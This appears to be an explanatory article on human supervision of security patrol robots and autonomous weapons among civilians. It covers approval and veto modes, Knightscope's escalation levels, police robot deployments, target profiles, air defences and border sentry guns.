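# Human supervision of security robots and autonomous weapons among civilians

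## What human supervision of a robot or weapon means

A patrol robot and an armed sentry can both detect a person at a fence at night. The patrol robot, an unarmed machine that moves around a site and reports to people, sends an alert to a guard. The sentry, a gun on a mount with cameras and heat sensors, could fire. The two may use much the same sensors and software to detect people, and they can make the same mistake, such as marking a night-shift worker as an intruder. A guard who gets the false alert can walk over and find a colleague, but if the sentry fires, the worker may be shot before anyone can check.

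Human supervision of a robot or weapon consists of what people see of the machine's work, what they must decide themselves and what they can still stop. Armies, police forces and private security firms all have to settle these things for the machines they use. This is hardest where most of the people in front of the sensors are civilians.

### Autonomy by function

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it carries out a task without someone directing it at that moment, while for philosophers the word implies an agent that makes its own choices. Lundgren and Wood (2026) insist on this difference in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that machines execute processes and do not make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law. When people in this field write that a weapon "selects" a target, they mean roughly that its software has matched sensor readings against a stored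 description and passed on the result.

A machine can be autonomous in one task but not in another, so asking whether the whole machine is autonomous is rarely useful. Five functions cover most of what matters: moving, detecting, identifying, selecting and acting. Detecting means registering that something is there, such as a warm shape near a wall. Identifying means categorizing it, for example as a person rather than a deer, or a tank rather than a truck. Selecting means choosing it as the thing to act on. Acting can mean anything from sending a text message to firing a weapon. Military planners use the same idea but divide the sequence into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

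*من يقرر إطلاق النار*, a November 2026 article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, gives the example of an armed drone that can fly to its destination automatically while a human operator watches the camera picture, picks the target and decides to fire. That drone has a good deal of autonomy in moving but none in selecting or acting. A sentry gun bolted to a roof cannot move, yet it might perform the other four functions alone. The gun is a greater worry for passers-by than the drone, even though the drone looks more like a robot.

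The stage at which the machine takes over also matters. Lundgren and Wood consider it much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a person has already found than for a machine to find the target and hand the tracking to a person. The second arrangement leaves the hardest question, whether something is a target at all, to the machine.

The functions also don't have to sit in one machine. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes networks in which one sensor collects data, another node checks it and a third fires, with the roles shifting as circumstances change. He argues that under a literal reading of the definition UN experts agreed in September 2026, equipment that isn't a weapon could count as part of one simply because it can contribute to targeting. A patrol robot's camera could be such equipment, so anyone judging the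 supervision of an unarmed robot should find out where its alerts go.

### Approval, veto, full autonomy and remote control

Writers on the subject describe the path from detection to action as a loop, with the person in it, on it or out of it.

Under approval supervision (a human in the loop), the machine acts only after a person approves that specific action. For example, a robotic sentry marks a figure at the fence, and its gun fires only if an operator studies the picture and authorises the shot. An officer who permits fire on any tank of a certain model has instead approved a category, and the machine then picks the tanks. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes the same distinction. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count as a selection. The Chair of the UN expert group recorded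 a similar understanding in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

An operator can approve a target some time before the weapon strikes it. The directive groups "fire and forget" missiles with the weapons whose targets an operator has selected, although nobody controls the missile after launch. This applies only if the crew's procedures make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the chosen targets. That may be a fair assumption about a warship on open water, but people in a street will have moved since the operator looked.

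Software that only recommends targets also counts as supervision by approval, because a person formally makes the decision, even if they approve in a few seconds. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that the draft UN definition of autonomous weapons would not cover such software.

Under veto supervision (a human on the loop), the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Defence against incoming missiles is the usual example, because a large salvo can arrive faster than a crew could approve each interception. The American directive requires that operators of such weapons be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A crew defending against a salvo can limit the damage by halting a system that has begun to misfire, but when a weapon fires a single shot at one person, a veto is useless unless it comes before the shot.

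Under full autonomy (a human out of the loop), no person approves each individual action or can stop it. One example is a missile that homes in on radar signals and has no link to its crew after launch. A person still chooses to launch the missile and sets its limits. But as the Turkish broadcaster A News explained in November 2026, the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

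A remote-controlled robot is not an autonomous weapon, because a person directs its actions from a distance. For example, a police officer might steer an armed robot down a corridor by camera and press the button that fires its weapon.

The table sets the functions beside the form of supervision for five typical machines.

| Machine | Moving | Detecting and identifying | Selecting | Acting | Supervision |
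|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot that alerts a guard | Machine | Machine | Machine, for the alert | Machine sends the alert; guard responds | None over the alert; the guard decides the response |
| Armed drone on autopilot | Machine | Person, by camera | Person | Person | Remote control of the weapon |
| Sentry gun with an operator | Fixed | Machine | Machine proposes, person confirms | Machine, after approval | Approval |
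| Missile defence battery | Fixed | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless the crew stops it | Veto |
| Radar-homing missile | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Full autonomy |

The first row shows that a machine can act without supervision and do little harm if it only sends a message. A form of supervision applies to an action rather than to a whole machine. The same patrol robot might send alerts freely but need a guard's approval before it sounds a siren. Some weapons also have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a buyer or inspector has to know which mode the crew will use and who may change it.

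### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets (use force against them) without further action by a person. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces this definition to a 2012 American directive. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, reports that the definition's 2023 version is still the one scholars cite most. The definition depends only on what the weapon does, so it doesn't require artificial intelligence, and Lundgren and Wood point out that even landmines fit it.

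Lundgren and Wood argue that the word "lethal" in the UN's name for these weapons describes a use more than a machine, since a household hammer can kill and high explosive aimed only at equipment need not. The word "identify" adds a further condition to "select" and "engage". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers at the consultation were uneasy about "identify" because it might narrow the class of weapons covered. Lundgren and Wood, however, use the word in their own definition.

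Governments have an interest in how narrowly "autonomous weapon" is defined. Until recently the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition served that political aim. They also object to the broad American definition, which covers so many different weapons that it gives little help with any one of them. They propose a basic definition to which people add details such as the target class or the functions that run without a person. This is sound advice for a supervisor, because an assurance that a weapon "is not autonomous" means little until the seller says who or what performs each function.

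The UN definition classifies a weapon by what it is capable of, and the Chair told delegates before they adopted it that the purpose of the design makes no difference. A sentry gun that can fire by itself would therefore still be an autonomous weapon while its operator keeps it in approval mode. Lundgren and Wood find the capability test far too broad, since an interceptor built only to hit missiles can also kill people when debris falls on a town. They have a point about how much the law would cover, but the gun's capability still matters to the people near it, because changing one setting would remove the operator from the decision.

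### What makes a civilian setting ambiguous

An ambiguous civilian setting is a place where most people are civilians and neither appearance nor behaviour reliably shows who is a threat. Weapons are a poor sign because guards carry them, as do hunters, farmers and householders with permits in many countries. Clothes are also unreliable because fighters may dress like everyone else. Movement can mislead too, since frightened people sometimes run straight towards a checkpoint and someone who has planned an attack may walk.

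Better cameras solve only part of this problem. A weapon works from a target profile, the set of sensor signs, such as shape, heat or movement, that it treats as a target. Those signs don't include the reason a shopkeeper is holding a rifle, and a sharper picture only shows the rifle more clearly. Lundgren and Wood note that methods for recognising vehicles and other platforms are more reliable than methods for judging whether a person is a combatant.

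A machine can identify a target correctly and still be wrong by the time it acts, because the target's status can change. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time but returned to purely civilian use before the strike. The organisation wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, because they pose much less of this risk. People change status faster than objects. A fighter who drops his weapon and surrenders gains protection at once, and recognising the surrender may mean reading a gesture in its context, as Al Bayan explained in its account of the Red Cross position. The law of war's rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, applies when the machine acts as well as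 when it identifies the target.

How ambiguous a situation is depends on the place and time. The same sentry with the same operator could be tolerable if the fence in the opening example surrounds a depot in a deserted area, but reckless if it runs behind a row of houses. The Red Cross also warns that weapons built to target people in war may come to be used in law enforcement, where civilians are present in nearly every setting.

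### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in the 2010s as a description of what supervision should achieve. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, coined it, according to the Future of Life Institute, and much of the UN discussion came to centre on it. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can keep approving a machine's actions without time to check them or the information needed to refuse, and few people would call that control. The phrase has never had a settled meaning, however. Lundgren and Wood quote the scholar Heather Roff, who described it as a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table.

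Official texts use other words. The American directive speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves out "control". The UN negotiators' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In its statement to the final session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to put "human" before both nouns. By the end of that week, the Turkish delegate was referring to "control and human judgment" in the text, and said for the record that Türkiye did not read this as requiring constant direct human control. Human Rights Watch still uses the older phrase.

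The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about timing. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that delegates in 2025 considered whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. If they can, a commander who sets the area, duration and type of target may have exercised enough control, and a fully autonomous weapon could meet the requirement. If they cannot, someone has to be there to approve or veto the engagement. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Austria said that humans must always remain in control, while Russia wanted to leave the forms of control to each state, according to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

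A supervisor cannot read off from any of these phrases how many operators a night shift needs, or what they should see before they approve. For a particular machine in a particular place, the answer takes six steps:

1. Describe what the machine does, function by function.
2. Decide which decisions a person must take.
3. Estimate how often the machine will be wrong about civilians there.
4. Test any case for full autonomy against that estimate.
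5. Choose a form of supervision and check that it works in practice.
6. Compare the result with the rules for police, private security or armed forces, whichever apply.

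## How patrol and inspection robots work

The Knightscope K5 is a wheeled security robot about 1.6 metres tall that weighs 190 kilograms. Its Californian maker leases it to car parks, hospitals, casinos and some police departments. This section describes the K5 function by function because Knightscope has published the steps for passing an event from the robot to a person, and journalists have asked former customers how well their robots worked.

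### From site survey to patrol

Knightscope's staff first survey the site, remotely and then in person, to find a place for the charging dock and check the mobile signal. Installation and debugging take three to five days each, according to Donaldson's *In safe hands*, a trade-press profile that relies on interviews with the founders. While Knightscope was preparing its first deployments, Rash (2014), in *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun*, described a half-hour training run in which the robot mapped the area it would patrol. Operators could then edit the map and mark areas the robot must keep out of.

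The current model senses its surroundings with sonar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and its software uses the readings to locate the robot on a map. It relies less on satellite positioning because the signal is poor indoors and between tall buildings. Drawing exclusion areas on the map is a form of supervision that happens before the first patrol. If the person editing the map forgets to exclude a flight of steps, only the sensors can keep the robot from falling down them.

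Customers set the patrol schedule through a web page. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes a student project that used Knightscope's robots. In that project, a security officer picks a saved set of waypoints at the start of a shift, and software joins them into a path that stays inside lanes open to the robot. The K5 travels at up to three miles an hour, a walking pace that Knightscope says it chose for safety. Donaldson says the robot has "Level 5 autonomy", a term from self-driving cars that means it moves without a driver. Knightscope's escalation scheme also has a Level 5, which is unrelated and refers to a human.

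As it moves, the K5 records with four cameras, a heat camera and four microphones. Its software detects people, number plates and electronic devices, and can raise an alert when someone is in a restricted area. The alert depends on a rule about place and time, so a cleaner who stays late sets it off just as a burglar would.

Someone then has to be available to receive the alert, Knightscope co-founder Stacy Stephens told Rash in 2014. Donaldson found that police customers can send the robot's live video to emergency dispatchers or assigned officers. Apartment complexes, which usually can't keep anyone at a screen all night, rely on Knightscope's analysts. The company also remotely monitors each robot's battery and general health. A technician checking battery levels may never look at the camera, so a buyer shouldn't count this monitoring as supervision of the patrol.

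### Knightscope's seven levels

Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force* sets out seven levels between the first detection and the arrival of the police. In *Meet the Autonomous Security Force*, the company's chief executive, Li (2026), explains what happens at each level.

| Level | Who or what acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots and fixed sensors | They patrol, detect and classify activity |
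| 2 | Software ("AI agents") | It sorts events and closes the ones it classes as routine |
| 3 | Robots, cameras and software | Cameras cue one another, robots move towards the event, automatic warnings play |
| 4 | Analyst at a remote centre | Checks every event the software passes on, speaks to people on site, coordinates a response |
| 5 | Lead at the remote centre | Assesses the risk and decides whether to escalate |
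| 6 | Guard on site, armed or unarmed | Responds in person |
| 7 | Police | Step in once the "legal threshold" is met |

Levels 1 to 3 run without a person. Human verification begins at Level 4, where an analyst also coordinates dispatch. The lead at Level 5 has authority to escalate and is named in the incident record. A customer should therefore settle in writing whether the analyst can send a guard without asking the lead. An older Knightscope service used "post orders" for this purpose, a document for each site that listed whom to contact and how to escalate each type of incident.

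The analyst checks only what the software passes on. At Level 2, in Li's words, the software will "auto-resolve routine events before they ever reach a person". It therefore filters out events without supervision before anyone decides how to respond. A customer can use a web browser to order a K5 to park itself, but no one can overrule the software when it closes an event they never saw.

Knightscope says that its software clears away the 90% of events that don't matter, and Li writes that roughly nine in ten alarms from older systems are false. Both figures are the company's own claims, and neither measures how often the software dismisses events that do matter. Software that closed nine in ten events at random would also clear away 90% of them, including most of the ones that matter.

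Some automatic sorting is reasonable, because a person who had to check every detection would soon stop checking carefully. But the sorting is hardest in the cases that matter most. Observer's *Why Robots Observe, But Humans Still Decide* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of a police robot that finds someone lying on the pavement at 3 a.m. The person may be drunk, unconscious or the victim of an assault. The article claims that patrol robots make no decisions of their own. That may be true of the use of force, but the software does decide which detections to bring to a human's attention. If it classes the person on the pavement as a routine rough sleeper, no human gets to decide how to respond.

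The designer's list of what counts as abnormal makes a large difference. The Carnegie Mellon students' list includes loitering, trespassing and a person lying down. When their system flags one, it sends the robot there and switches the officer's screen to live video. The officer then confirms the emergency or dismisses the alert. The software must also recognise what is on the list, and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, says AI can't handle the ambiguous situations that guards and police face every day. She told Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom whose investigation appeared as 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, that AI decision systems can perform "miserably" on situations outside their training data.

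Knightscope promises to log every AI decision in a form that customers can export. A customer can ask for the events the software closed as well as those it escalated, and have someone review a sample each week. The review would come too late to help the people involved, but it would show what kinds of event the software discards.

The automatic warnings at Level 3 are also unsupervised, and they are the robot's first direct action toward a member of the public. A warning played to the wrong person is usually just a nuisance. In Tempe, Arizona, a security robot from another company, Daxbot, told an onlooker to leave the premises, and a video of him outwitting it appeared on *America's Funniest Home Videos*. Mistakes can have more serious consequences at Level 6. Li told Donaldson that arming the robots is a "bright red line" he won't cross, but the guard who answers the robot's alert may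 carry a weapon, and what that guard expects to find depends partly on what the software reported.

### Robots that enter before officers

Police in the Polish city of Łódź have a four-legged robot that an officer steers with a handheld controller. RMF24's *Czworonożna platforma krocząca, czyli policyjny robot wkracza do akcji* explains that it can enter a room first, send back pictures and relay spoken commands to anyone inside. The European Union helped pay for it under a programme on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, the police say the robot cannot replace officers' experience, judgement and decisions. That claim is easier to believe of this robot than of a patrol robot, because the officer at the controls does the identifying and selecting. However, the officer has to judge the room from a camera picture and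 may miss something that would be obvious from the doorway.

The best-known patrol and inspection robot is Spot, a four-legged machine from the Massachusetts company Boston Dynamics. More than 60 bomb squads and police tactical teams in the United States and Canada use it, according to a Bloomberg article reproduced by HuffPost Greece. An operator steers it with a tablet while watching live video. In Florida in 2022, police sent a Spot towards a man who had crashed a car while trying to kidnap his son, to see whether the man was armed. In Massachusetts, officers used one to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint, then moved in with tear gas. An unarmed robot can therefore be used in an operation involving force, even though people make the decisions and fire the gas.

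US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) disclosed in August 2026 that it planned to spend up to $2 million on Spot robots. It would operate them remotely for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment", according to a government funding document quoted in NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). ICE also said that the robot doesn't replace officers or human judgement. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found a contract record showing that the agency signed an order for the robots on 25 September without seeking competing bids. It chose Cerberus, a version of Spot equipped to detect explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

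Scripps News' *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (2026) reports that the order covers four robots and an arm that can look on top of closets and bunk beds and into some crawl spaces. Boston Dynamics told Scripps News that any suggestion the robots would support detentions or deportations was false. The Daily Beast's *ICE Goes Full RoboCop With $2 Million Mechanical Mutts* cites an NBC News report in which an official said the robots would scout buildings and help officers judge whether it was safe to enter, but wouldn't make arrests. This is hard to reconcile with the company's denial, because if officers then go in and detain someone, the robot has supported a detention.

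It is also unclear how much of the work a person will control. The contract documents describe Cerberus as able to carry out repeated autonomous missions with little operator input, according to UA.News' *Over 300 Boston Dynamics employees oppose ICE deal*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica. Remote operation is therefore only one way to use the machine. ICE hasn't said where it will use the robots or how it will train their operators.

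### A patrol vehicle that flags suspects

Dubai Police's DPR2 is a driverless electric vehicle meant mainly for residential neighbourhoods. It compares faces and number plates with lists of wanted people and cars. It also uses what the police call predictive behavioural analysis to pick out fights, thefts and people carrying blades. Gulf News (2026) reports that the vehicle automatically alerts the police operations room when it detects suspected criminal behaviour, and officers then take any necessary action. An officer at the force's own exhibition stand gave this description of what the vehicle is supposed to do, so it is not evidence of how well the vehicle works.

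The DPR2 is supervised much like Knightscope's K5, at least on paper, with the robot sending alerts and people responding. A K5 alert about a restricted area only means that somebody is there, but a DPR2 alert can identify a particular resident as wanted or as behaving like a criminal. Officers can check an identity by asking for papers. They have no similar way to check whether behavior is suspicious, because a man carrying a knife home from a kitchen shop looks much the same on camera as one carrying it to a fight. Officers have to stop him to question him, possibly with their own weapons drawn.

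### The deployment record

Proof News searched news articles and contacted contract holders to find American security robot deployments since 2015. It found at least 21, of which at least 13 had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

These numbers don't give a failure rate, because a news search will miss many unpublicised private contracts. Knightscope claims 434 clients, though many may lease only its fixed towers or emergency phones. Some programmes ended for reasons other than performance. Salem, Oregon, switched off three Daxbots in a parking garage after a three-month trial because it had no more money for them. Other customers have stayed, including the police in Huntington Park, California, who signed up for a sixth year with Knightscope. Still, the count shows that many customers who tried a robot in public view didn't keep it.

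Dublin, Ohio, put a K5 robot in a parking garage in July 2025 and withdrew it in May 2026, less than halfway through a two-year pilot. In nearly ten months the robot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests, a city spokesperson said in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026). The contract for two robots cost just over $128,000, but the city deployed only one and expected a refund of about $60,000, according to WHIO's *Ohio city discontinues police robot program after failing to meet operational needs*. Folha de Pernambuco's *Robô policial é desativado nos EUA após 10 meses de patrulhamento* reports that nobody pressed the robot's emergency button.

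Dublin's zero has at least three possible explanations. The garage may have been quiet anyway, the robot may have scared offenders away, or it may have missed what they did. Critics have treated the number as proof that the robot was useless, but the city would need its other crime reports from the same garage, before and during the pilot, to know which explanation is right. The cause was also unclear in Salem, where complaints about the garage fell sharply after the robots left. A police sergeant couldn't say whether new traffic-calming measures or a lingering effect of the patrols explained the drop. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that visible cameras may deter some crime but that robots are "security theater". There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether he is right.

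San Antonio's airport tested a robot for one month in 2024. Staff saw it struggle to scan badges, communicate and find its way around, and it didn't respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. The airport decided against a one-year lease for $21,000.

Knightscope has since moved towards more human involvement. In 2026 it bought a company that supplies guards, and its *security guards technology challenge* now argues that robots shouldn't work alone and that people should verify events and "manage ambiguity". This is partly a sales pitch for the guards, but it also goes against the original interest of a company that set out to sell robots.

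### How unarmed robots fail

The five kinds of failure in these machines are collisions, missed events, false alerts, wrong identifications and intrusive surveillance. These failures differ most in whether anyone notices in time to correct them.

In 2016 a Knightscope robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company said that the robot had veered to avoid him and that he ran backwards into it. Even if that is accurate, a machine this heavy needs to be safe around toddlers, including when they run into it. An analyst watching by video could hardly have stopped the robot in time, and after the impact a person can only help the child and change the robot's settings. Supervision is more useful beforehand, when someone decides the robot's speed, its route and the hours when it may mix with a crowd.

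Missed events are the hardest to notice because no alert reaches anyone. The sensors may fail to register someone, the software may close the event, or the alert may never arrive. Li told Donaldson that mobile network outages, even in large cities, had surprised his engineers. A person can correct a miss only if something else reveals it, as the door alarm did in San Antonio. If a site removes its old alarms and guards when the robot arrives, it loses its way of finding out what the robot misses.

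A false alert, by contrast, reaches a person who can correct it. In the Carnegie Mellon students' example, people playing frisbee set off an alert, and the officer sees them on the live video and dismisses it with a click. This works as long as someone checks each alert before anyone acts on it and there are few enough alerts to check. The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how rare real intruders are at the site.

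Wrong identifications are more dangerous because the error is tied to a named person. An operator can catch a misread number plate by comparing it with the photograph. A false face match is harder to catch from a control room because the two faces probably look alike, and the error may only be discovered after officers have stopped the wrong person.

A robot can conduct intrusive surveillance while working as designed. The K5's cameras sit roughly at eye level, which makes faces easier to see. *What the Watchbot Sees*, an article on Knightscope's robots, describes how the one in Huntington Park compared its pictures with police databases of persons of interest. The robot also collected signals from nearby wireless devices, which can be used to track the people carrying them. The police could view or download all of this for two weeks. An operator who approves or rejects alerts cannot affect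 what is collected, because the robot collects the data whether or not it raises an alert. Deleting the recordings helps only if nobody has copied them, so the main decision is what to collect. Residents may override that decision. New York's police gave up a leased Spot in 2021 after a public outcry over surveillance, although they later revived the programme and bought two.

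## How weapons that select their own targets work

A weapon that selects its own targets can fire based only on a sensor match. In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), Richard Moyes describes all such weapons as using the same process, in which sensors collect data, a machine analyses it, and the weapon applies force if the result meets certain conditions.

Moyes contrasts this with ordinary guns and artillery, which apply force to a "where and when". The gunner picks a place and time because they believe the target is there. A landmine or a missile interceptor applies force to a "what". It strikes anything that produces the right sensor readings, wherever and whenever they occur, within limits that people set beforehand.

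### From activation to assessment

The table follows one engagement and marks where a person may stand at each step. Few weapons have someone at every step.

| Step | What happens | Where a person may stand |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and limits | The crew switches the weapon on and sets its area, duration and types of target | Always present, even with full autonomy |
| Search | Sensors sweep the area | Can point the sensors or narrow the area |
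| Detection | Software registers an object | Can watch the same sensor picture |
| Tracking | Software follows the object and predicts its path | Can compare the track with other information, such as flight plans |
| Matching | Software compares the readings with the target profile | Can check whether the object really is what the profile stands for |
| Selection | Software picks one object from those that match | Can make the choice or change the order |
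| Decision to fire | The weapon fires, or waits for approval | Approves, can veto, or is absent |
| Engagement | The shot, or the drone's final dive | Can abort only with a working link and enough time |
| Assessment | Someone looks at the result | Can cease fire, change the limits or send help |

Without an operator, the weapon fires when it detects a match for its target profile and the other conditions hold. The last human decision was therefore to activate it, perhaps hours earlier. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that each attack legally begins at activation.

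The limits set at the start therefore matter a great deal. The ICRC (2016) listed the usual ones for weapons already in service: a single task, targets that are mostly objects and vehicles, a restricted area and period, and a procedure for switching the weapon off. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) gives the example of Norway's Naval Strike Missile. Before launch, the operator gives the missile an area to search, judges whether civilians or friendly forces might be inside it, and sets the altitude and minimum flight time. The missile then looks for ships of the right type. If the operator has overlooked a ferry route, the passengers' safety depends on how well the missile's software can distinguish ferries from warships.

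Assessing a strike can also be difficult, because a drone that explodes on impact destroys its own camera and its crew needs another way to find out what it hit.

### Target profiles

The sensor pattern in a target profile may be a weight (for many landmines), a heat shape (for some anti-tank weapons), a sound (for some torpedoes) or a radar signature (for some missile defences). Article 36's podcast *Target profiles and labels* describes these patterns as a simplification of reality, and problems arise from what they leave out.

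Landmines show the problem in its simplest form. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a pressure of more than 10 kilograms. Its designer means it for soldiers, but most two-year-olds and many dogs weigh more than that. Raising the threshold to 150 kilograms, as in Moyes's example of an anti-vehicle mine, excludes nearly everyone on foot. But a school bus can still set off the mine just as an army truck can, and this isn't a malfunction, because both vehicles fit the target profile.

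Designers can narrow a target profile by adding conditions, but the weapon will then fail to recognise some real targets. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile searches for armoured vehicles and can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings from high-resolution radar images. For the Naval Strike Missile, operators build silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models from photographs of ships. Kongsberg, the manufacturer, told customers that the chance of the missile inadvertently attacking a civilian ship was close to zero. This was a sales claim, but it is plausible when the target is a warship with a distinctive outline on open water.

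Combatants have no comparable silhouette. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A sensor could register similar movements from both. A more detailed model of the human body would help somewhat, but a profile built on posture would still have to account for soldiers who are unconscious or who are in pain and gesturing incoherently.

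### What the person who activates the weapon does not know

The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a description of a target, whereas someone who fires a rifle at a person has chosen that person, even if they are mistaken about who it is. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people* (2023) quotes the Red Cross as saying that "it is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user". The user doesn't know which object or person will fit the description first, or when and where in the area that will happen, so they can't know who will be nearby.

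The size of this gap depends on the limits on the weapon's targets, area and time. A captain who activates a gun against incoming missiles doesn't know which missile it will hit, but knows that the target will be fast, close to the ship and heading towards it. If a commander lets a drone search 20 square kilometres for two hours instead of one square kilometre for ten minutes, the product of area and time is 240 times larger. The danger to civilians won't rise in proportion, since they aren't spread evenly, but the commander has far more possible strikes to judge in advance.

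The ICRC wants users to check every strike the weapon could make throughout the area and period in which it operates, including after foreseeable changes. It considers this possible only under strict constraints. Such a check would not work for a weapon whose software keeps learning after activation because, as the ICRC (2026) points out, the user could no longer predict or explain what the weapon does.

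The gap is usually small in current practice, with mines the main exception. The ICRC found that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

### Defences against missiles and drones

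Automatic air defence dates back to the Second World War, and at least 89 countries had such systems when SIPRI counted them in 2017. A radar finds an object, and software works out its speed and path. Phalanx, an American gun that protects ships at close range, applies three tests. The object must be getting closer, its predicted path must end at the ship, and its speed must fall between two limits, which crews can adjust by hand.

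This is a good target profile because it describes an attack in progress. Hardly anything harmless flies straight at a warship at missile speed. The profile works less well against cheap drones, which may fly no faster than a light aircraft. If a crew lowers the minimum speed to catch drones, the profile also includes more harmless traffic, and the crew has to use other information to tell them apart.

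Some of that information comes from outside the weapon. Crews load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft and use them to mark out zones where firing is safe. Larger missile defences also send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The query can only confirm friendly aircraft, so one that doesn't answer may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Short-range guns rarely have this equipment. The ship-based Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats, but its land version can only engage incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes this difference to the higher risk of hitting the wrong target on land.

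Most air defences offer both approval and veto modes. The British Rapier took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, which was enough time for a trained operator to press a button but hardly enough to check a doubtful track. SIPRI assumed that short-range guns normally run in veto mode, because they are the last line of defence, while crews of longer-range systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome choose the mode to suit the threat.

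Active protection systems on tanks shoot down anti-tank rockets just before they hit. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, and designers have pushed reaction times below one millisecond. The crew can switch the system off, but there isn't time to approve or veto a single interception, so each shot is fully autonomous even with soldiers inside the vehicle. Because many of these systems use explosive rounds, the crew has to decide beforehand whether to leave the system on while people are walking beside the tank. The American military was slow to adopt the technology partly because of the danger to people nearby. Israel's Trophy system reportedly caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza war, which is encouraging but is evidence from only one conflict.

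Human operators can also misidentify targets. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system had reportedly shown the crew, correctly, that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. But the officers were under stress and expecting an attack, and they believed a combat aircraft was descending on them. In Patriot missile batteries, by contrast, the software itself has misidentified friendly aircraft.

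### Sentry guns on borders

Sentry guns look much more like armed patrol robots. They find people with ordinary and heat-sensing cameras. In 2017, SIPRI found only three models: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. All three recognised people mainly by heat and movement, so they couldn't tell a civilian from a soldier.

Public accounts of the SGR-A1, a gun built by Samsung, disagree about whether it could fire without a human command and whether it was deployed in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. Velez-Green, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in Lawfare that it guarded the zone and could identify and destroy targets autonomously. Human Rights Watch (2012) wrote that it could fire only if a human granted the command. In 2010, a Samsung spokesman had also denied that the gun could fire automatically at people it detected.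 SIPRI, which gives the most detailed account, says that the gun alerted an operator, who took control, spoke to the intruder over a loudspeaker and decided whether to shoot, and that each gun needed at least an operator and a commander. SIPRI also says that the army never fielded the gun in the zone, where the 1953 armistice forbids such weapons, but tried it out in Afghanistan and Iraq before retiring it.

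On balance, the evidence suggests that a person decided whether to fire whenever the SGR-A1 was in use. It is unclear whether the gun also had an automatic mode that its owners didn't use. The sources fall well short of supporting the use of the SGR-A1 as proof that robots already kill on their own at the Korean border.

According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the gun treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and then asks for an access code by voice. Its target profile is therefore based on location rather than identity. That might be defensible where civilians cannot go, but a defector from the North would enter the same zone without the code. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, but this helps only people who know the gesture and can make it.

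DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II gun to detect, challenge and shoot people without an operator, and claimed that it could lock on to a human-sized target 2.2 kilometres away at night. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM offered approval, veto and fully autonomous modes. In approval mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. DODAAM said that every customer had chosen this mode. The buyers, reportedly including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, were guarding air bases and similar sites, so even customers with a strong interest in security didn't want full autonomy. However, the claim about customers' choices comes from the manufacturer and is about a decade old.

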